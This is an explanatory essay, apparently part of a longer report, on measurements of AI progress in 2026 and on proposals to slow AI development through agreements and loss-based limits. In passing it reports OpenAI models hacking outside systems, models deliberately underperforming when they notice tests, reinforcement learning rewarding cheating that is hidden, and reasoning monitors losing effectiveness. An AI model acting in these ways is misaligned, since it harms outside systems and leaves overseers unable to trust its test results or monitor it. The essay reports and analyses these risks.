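In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend lines make the recent fall between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according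 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Difficulty alone would have slowed the fall rather than sped it up, because under the power law, steady growth in effective compute makes each year's fall a little smaller than the last. So OpenAI's effective compute must have started to grow much faster, unless the measurement is flawed.

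OpenAI's chart shows when each model came out but not how much compute went into training it. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against compute, which would help a lot in explaining the improvement. If OpenAI used a hundred times more compute, pretraining was as difficult as ever, whereas better methods would have reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Before 2026, the loss had barely moved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Anyone who followed AI only through this curve would have concluded by late 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

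### Better models at the same loss

Progress hadn't stopped, because OpenAI was improving its models through reinforcement learning. To show how much this added, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index, which Epoch AI created, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

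| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than o3's by more than a year's improvement at the old rate, but it scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

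A single obstacle is a weak basis for forecasting a slowdown. Pretraining did stall at OpenAI, but reinforcement learning was still new and there was a lot to gain from it. Rutherford's estimate of atomic energy failed for a similar reason, since he judged the methods he knew and physicists later found another.

Researchers can't count on finding a new method every time, though, and reinforcement learning may become difficult too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again.

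### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

If AI assistance caused the break, it could be the start of the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. AI took on more research during 2026, but the timing fits this explanation poorly. The LessWrong user dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in finished models. If so, a model released in February or March 2026 depended mostly on research from 2025. At Anthropic, AI was still leading only 1% of research and development in March 2026.

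Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, using compute it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a few overlapping training runs of three to four months each. Rapid progress from applying a backlog of research would not mean that OpenAI had become faster at doing research.

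gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, offers a partial test. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

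This fits gw's explanation well, since a company that never stalled has nothing to catch up on. But catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would have sped up at all. Most likely, catching up accounts for much of OpenAI's sevenfold break, and a smaller acceleration common to both companies has some other cause.

Some of the break may also be an artifact of measurement, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

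One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss rises even if the model is just as good. For example, a program of 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 has a total loss of 270. If a new tokenizer cuts the program into 270 tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of 1.00. The switch could therefore have hidden some of the progress made in the flat years. It couldn't explain a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

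The test data are another reason for caution. OpenAI measures loss on code, so it could lower that loss by training on more code, without improving its models as much at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the "boring" pretraining decisions that may still bring gains.

### Capability indices

Tests of what models can do don't show a sevenfold increase in the pace of improvement, though they should if AI as a whole had sped up that much. According to Techkoll, METR wrote in a research note of December 5 that neither ECI nor its own METR Capability Index has a break in its trend in early 2026.

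The note offers a possible explanation, which METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its main research. Models differ in how well they use extra output. With 10,000 words of working, one model may solve a problem it would have failed with 100, while another just rambles. The indices let models write at length, so a company can raise its scores by improving either the base model or how well the model uses extra output. If OpenAI relied mainly on longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly on better pretraining in 2026, its scores could have risen at an even pace throughout.

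The indices did speed up earlier, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for older models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI reports that ECI rose by about 6 points a year for the older models. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the ECI of the leading reasoning models rose from 137 to 150.

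Some curves that keep bending upward fit the individual measures about as well as the straight lines do, so the data can't show whether AI progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

Only WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no acceleration in progress. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, though it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Difficulty may be slowing AI much more in subjects that these measures hardly test.

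One of the three is METR's time horizon, the time a person needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time of the horizon changes by less than 10% in every reanalysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences in how fast people work would change them by more than a factor of two in either direction.

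Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the same doubling time represents more progress at today's task lengths than it did a few years ago.

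Tests can also make progress look slower than it is, because when the best models pass nearly everything in a test, further improvement barely raises their scores. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

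METR also studied Anthropic from the inside, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

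METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

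All of these numbers are above 1, so a slowdown at Anthropic is unlikely. The evidence for the industry as a whole is less clear. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

The cause of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Tadepalli's way of counting research compute puts AI's share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and thinks that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

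The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's leading scores are not rising four times as fast as they originally did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

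This explanation needs only one cause for two similar events. It also explains why the industry's indices show no new break, since Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. It would be less convincing if Anthropic had continued to speed up through 2026, which dprkay thinks may have happened. After redrawing METR's graph in several ways, dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of the year and reached double only recently. But dprkay adds that the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise.

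Anthropic's staff don't agree on the cause. Of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. Most of the best evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Even full publication might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very unsure about it.

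The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is also important. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers said they would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular programming test. A model can get much better at passing such tests without improving as much at producing work that people would accept.

METR looked for signs that difficulty would soon stop the acceleration and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

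### Mathematical problems that AI solved

Discoveries are a useful check on the indices because developers can train their models for a test, but not on the answer to an unsolved problem. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which METR describes as a look at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Several of the year's most famous results came after it was published.

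In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November mathematicians and AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

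The 167 years without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis show how hard the problem was for people, with the time and methods they had. Few mathematicians can work seriously on such a problem, and each has only a few decades to do it. Some of what many people would have called extreme natural difficulty was therefore a shortage of expert attention, which AI can now supply in large amounts.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. That limit applies to AI systems too, but it did not prevent one from making a major discovery.

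Difficulty is easier to see in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. The record rose by only one between 2006 and 2024, from at least 28 to at least 29. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026. But the searchers used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and the deeper question of whether ranks have a limit remains unanswered.

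Other famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November. Developers also have little reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve, so the announced successes can't show how often AI succeeds. The lists of simultaneous inventions had the same weakness.

Ideas in mathematics also take fewer resources to check than some ideas in AI research, which need a long training run. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas, and skeptics had named the need for such ideas as an obstacle to automating research. The proofs are weaker evidence that AI can choose well among ideas that take a lot of time and compute to test.

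### Explanations that later data could separate

The figures for 2026 rule out the claim that difficulty had already brought AI to a plateau. They also make it very unlikely that overall progress in capabilities sped up sevenfold. They can't show whether the returns to research effort are above or below 1, because staff, compute and AI assistance all grew at once. A company with more of all three and a backlog of unused ideas could speed up for a year or two even if its research was quickly getting harder.

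The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up the backlog. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up at several companies, including those that have already had their gains from reasoning models. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with an even lower loss, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, but one more data point isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

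The pace of AI development also depends on where gains in pretraining come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a little less than a doubling each year.

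If frontier models improved in the same way, pretraining could stall once developers had used and filtered all the good text, unless text written by models could replace it. Patel and Han didn't test that, and they have no particular reason to expect a stall. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, and they suspect that bigger models gain less from carefully chosen text. They also point out that better methods both saved compute and made much larger training runs possible.

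Finding better training text could become faster. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements were the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that worked best. Developers would still need enough compute to run these trials.

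## Current attempts to slow AI by agreement

Measurements from 2026 show no slowdown from difficulty, so anyone who wants slower progress soon will have to get it by agreement. People have been asking for such an agreement since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't agree quickly.

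No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. The signatories didn't say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

Companies turned instead to conditional promises. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. For example, a company might promise better security if its models become able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can make the same promise, because it requires little of them until a model reaches that capability. But the promise works only if tests can show when that happens, and Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to do this.

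### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 begins with inspection. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Inspection doesn't itself slow development, but a company is unlikely to hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

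Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and a joint promise not to train a better model could look like one.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei expects compliance to be hard to verify. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

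Anthropic has committed only to the outside evaluators, but it did so unilaterally, and Amodei wants governments to make other frontier developers do the same. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. It has also begun publishing figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people can oversee and interrupt its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. The compute figures could therefore help outsiders verify a slowdown, for example by showing whether a company had moved chips from building stronger models to safety research.

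METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were the closest thing so far to a trial of embedded evaluation. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended on it. But readers can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. A bank supervisor also keeps a bank's secrets from the public, but can report them to a government with the power to act. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on how much people trust conclusions they can't check.

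Companies have mostly just talked about coordinating. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement between American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

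*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that the signatories agreed to set up. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should oversee all of it and see that the company fixes any problems.

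Six companies have now accepted an outside auditor, a weaker form of Amodei's embedded evaluator. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

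Self-policing requires executives to listen when staff find a problem. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee and an auditor might make such warnings harder to ignore, but the companies would decide how much power each would have.

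The accord could help slow AI development in one way, by giving companies a forum to discuss a slower pace if they want one. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Altman has cited this promise in support of Pachocki's proposal for common limits.

The American government also has a voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, which Trump ordered officials to create in June. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration didn't plan to publish it. The public doesn't know which models the arrangement covers, what the thresholds are or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using tests that may be classified. Secrecy may be sensible for tests of cyberweapons, but rival companies and other countries can't check a secret threshold,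 so it can't serve as a shared limit.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

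Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't make governments do this, and his term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to keep up the pressure. Some pressure also comes from the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI.

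China's absence limits how much an agreement among democracies could slow AI. The best Chinese models are only about four months behind, so if every American developer stopped, Chinese developers would start advancing the frontier after about four months, or somewhat later because they would have no new American models to learn from. Even a perfect agreement among democracies might therefore delay progress by less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, unless export controls widen the gap.

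### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of November 22 is the most specific about what developers would refrain from doing. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

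One possible milestone is a new method of monitoring models to replace reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects the current method to keep getting worse and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. A developer would have to have the new method before training models for which the old one no longer works.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who singles out the log-perplexity range from 0.68 to 0.70 because he expects "further transformative capabilities" there. He doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe before anyone uses one.

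The range is a warning about where large changes may come, and Pachocki does not propose it as the first limit. He names neither a first limit nor a date for one, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The numbers have no special meaning. A log-perplexity of 0.69 happens to be what a model would score if it gave every correct token a probability of one half.

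Developers may not have long to agree. OpenAI's published losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.80 for its newest models. A further fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the fast rate that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, compared with four and a half years at the earlier rate. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a lower loss than the released ones, so the company may be closer to 0.70.

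A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute, which is what governments have usually considered. When algorithms improve, a developer can train a stronger model without using more compute, so the model can stay under a compute limit. For example, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes makes this point but isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure. A developer can also forecast loss before a large training run and measure it during the run, so it doesn't have to wait until training ends to learn whether a model exceeds the limit.

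### Comparing losses between companies

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same program. If the first model's tokenizer splits the program into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, the first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69. The second model then appears to have reached Pachocki's range, while the first appears far from it.

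This is a fair criticism of a carelessly defined limit, but the flaw is easy to fix. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

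Each company also measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so at present only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside organization could fairly easily assemble one test set for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The organization would have to keep the data secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

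A given loss is much harder to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Lowering loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. Developers would have to choose a limit without knowing how much of the possible improvement it allowed.

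Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried by this, because they think AI progress should slow down now, wherever the dangerous levels lie. That reply works for people who agree, but someone who wants to slow down only near the dangerous levels would still need to know where they are.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and three criticisms. The most important is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. If developers had adopted a loss limit of 0.90 in 2024, it would have allowed OpenAI to go from GPT-4o to the much stronger o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, which was weaker than o3.

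Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could produce a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models just by improving the later stages of training. That system could then help build even smarter ones without anyone crossing the limit. Pachocki's limit would also rest on "other measurements", which could cover reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say what they would be.

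Kaplan's second criticism is that a developer can change the score by changing how it sets up the training or formats the test. Here a company would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas gaming a test usually means making a model look better. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test, which makes its loss infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

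Sometimes it might not be clear what counts as gaming. For example, a company could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change the model's loss on the ordinary test. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, and that seems right as long as companies don't deliberately sabotage their own scores. Evaluators with the access Amodei proposes could look for sabotage, so the two plans complement each other.

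Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern is worth taking seriously because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting results, which a model can sometimes do by cheating and hiding it. A limit that did not restrict reinforcement learning might therefore slow the safer kind of progress and speed up the more dangerous kind.

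### Other ways to set a limit

Kaplan doesn't reject shared limits. He writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he would track several things at once: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and others.

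These measures are much more closely related to the actual dangers than loss is. They are also harder to trust, because a model may deliberately underperform when it notices a test, and METR already finds the abilities relevant to AI research hard to measure. Loss is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Using both would make sense, and the two companies have similar positions on this, since Pachocki never suggested relying on loss alone.

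Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, argues that limiting models' capabilities at all is a mistake. He wants to slow the research itself, because companies barred from training stronger models can still discover better ways to train them. He prefers caps on compute, or else deployment lags, which make companies wait before they use a new model. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a serious problem for Pachocki's milestones, because developers eager to continue could declare a new monitoring method good enough, and critics might be unable to prove them wrong.

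Larsen and colleagues agree that other proposals would work better, but they would still welcome a limit on loss if a reasonable outside party enforced it. They argue that a flawed standard could be improved later and that extending a standard would be easier than creating one. The main risk they see is that companies might adopt the weak limit and then feel no need for a stronger one, but they think the benefits most likely outweigh this risk.

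### Progress stored up for a later jump

If researchers keep working during a pause, they may simply save up their progress and release it all when the pause ends. People who study AI call the stored-up progress an overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one:

| What developers limit | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|
| The loss of new models | Better algorithms that nobody has used at full scale |
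| Compute for making AI more capable | Chips that a company could switch back to that work |
| The use of new models | Stronger models that are waiting for release |

Stored algorithms are a particular worry because, unlike data centers, they are easy to steal. A competitor who learned a company's best unused ideas could get ahead while the company was still holding back.

Loss for OpenAI's models barely moved for about two years, much as it would have under a limit, and then fell seven times as fast. If the LessWrong user gw is right that OpenAI was catching up in 2026, this was an accidental example of such a jump.

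Whether a later jump cancels the benefit of a pause depends on when the pause ends. Suppose that AI would otherwise reach some dangerous level in 24 months. Developers stop training stronger models for the first 12 months, but research continues, and by month 18 they have used it to catch up to where they would have been without the pause. They still reach the dangerous level in month 24, so the pause has not delayed it, and 18 months of progress has taken place in six.

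But if the limit lasts for 30 months, it delays the dangerous level by at least six months, no matter how large the overhang is. So a pause is most useful if developers keep it past the point where they would otherwise have reached that level, or lift it slowly enough that they can't use up the overhang all at once. Pachocki's milestones would help if developers honored them, because they tie the end of each limit to progress in monitoring rather than to a date.

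Larsen and colleagues reply to the objection along the same lines. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay. If the limits last or developers lift them gradually, the jump may never happen. The example also used the worst case, in which developers catch up completely. Developers need to test some ideas in a large model to learn whether they work, and they couldn't run those tests during the pause.

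Larsen and colleagues would also like to restrict algorithmic progress. Governments can't stop researchers from having ideas, but they could limit the compute researchers need to test them. If Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate is right and research labor can't replace compute, capping the compute for experiments would greatly slow the discovery of new algorithms. If their other estimate is right, researchers would make up for much of the lost compute. The natural difficulty of AI research could therefore make deliberate restraint more effective, as the difficulty of making fissile material did for nuclear weapons.

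### Whether anyone has slowed down

No AI developer has measurably slowed down yet. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the acceleration came during calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's loss has been falling faster than ever.

These figures are a poor test of the promises, though. METR finished its visit in late October, only weeks after Amodei's essay, and a model released this fall depends on research and training done before the essay. Either company might also have moved faster if nobody there had been worried. But nothing in the White House accord, the Paris Call, or Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators requires anyone to delay a model, so these agreements are unlikely to be the reason if progress slows in 2027.

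AI companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Basu writes that Anthropic's plans to go public lay out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and include a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might relieve some of the pressure to grow, but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

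Greater disclosure by the companies is the clearest achievement so far. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and the company did so four days later. In 2023, outsiders could not have used such data to tell whether a pause was working. A developer could now show that it had stopped at an agreed loss while it still had the chips to go lower, but none has done so yet.

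## Relying on difficulty compared with relying on restraint

A government that wants AI to develop at a manageable pace can count on the research being hard, on developers holding back, or on both. It has to choose before anyone knows which will work, so it needs to know how each could fail and whether anyone could repair the damage.

### How each could fail

Nobody can test in advance how hard a problem will be. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a hydrogen bomb that American scientists exploded in 1954. They expected it to release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had left out of their calculations also fueled the explosion. Those scientists were specialists predicting the behavior of a single device, whereas estimates of how quickly AI research gets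 harder are much rougher. Most of the published ranges allow for both a slowdown and explosive growth in AI progress.

An agreement to limit AI development is easier to check than a natural difficulty. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centers and read training records, so they may notice a violation before it does much harm. But they can do this only where the parties let them in. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a biological weapons program for years under a treaty that provided for no inspections.

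Difficulty and restraint can both fail suddenly. The discovery of fission turned the atomic bomb from a fantasy into an engineering problem, and one country that abandons an agreement may lead its rivals to do the same. Governments can then punish a country that breaks a treaty, bring it back in, or write stricter rules, as they did after India's nuclear test in 1974, but they cannot undo a discovery.

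Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and isn't the Barnett who helped write the Mechanize essay.) He sorts the possible failures by whether anyone could reverse them. He counts a state's refusal of inspections as reversible, because the state can change its mind. He considers algorithmic improvements and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

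### Who slows down, and which work

Natural difficulty slows every developer, including those in countries that would never sign an agreement, though it is less of an obstacle for those who can copy the leader. An agreement slows only those who keep it, and a company's own promise slows only that company.

For example, Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. The delay is too recent to show up in any measurement of AI progress. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months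 ahead of Chinese models.

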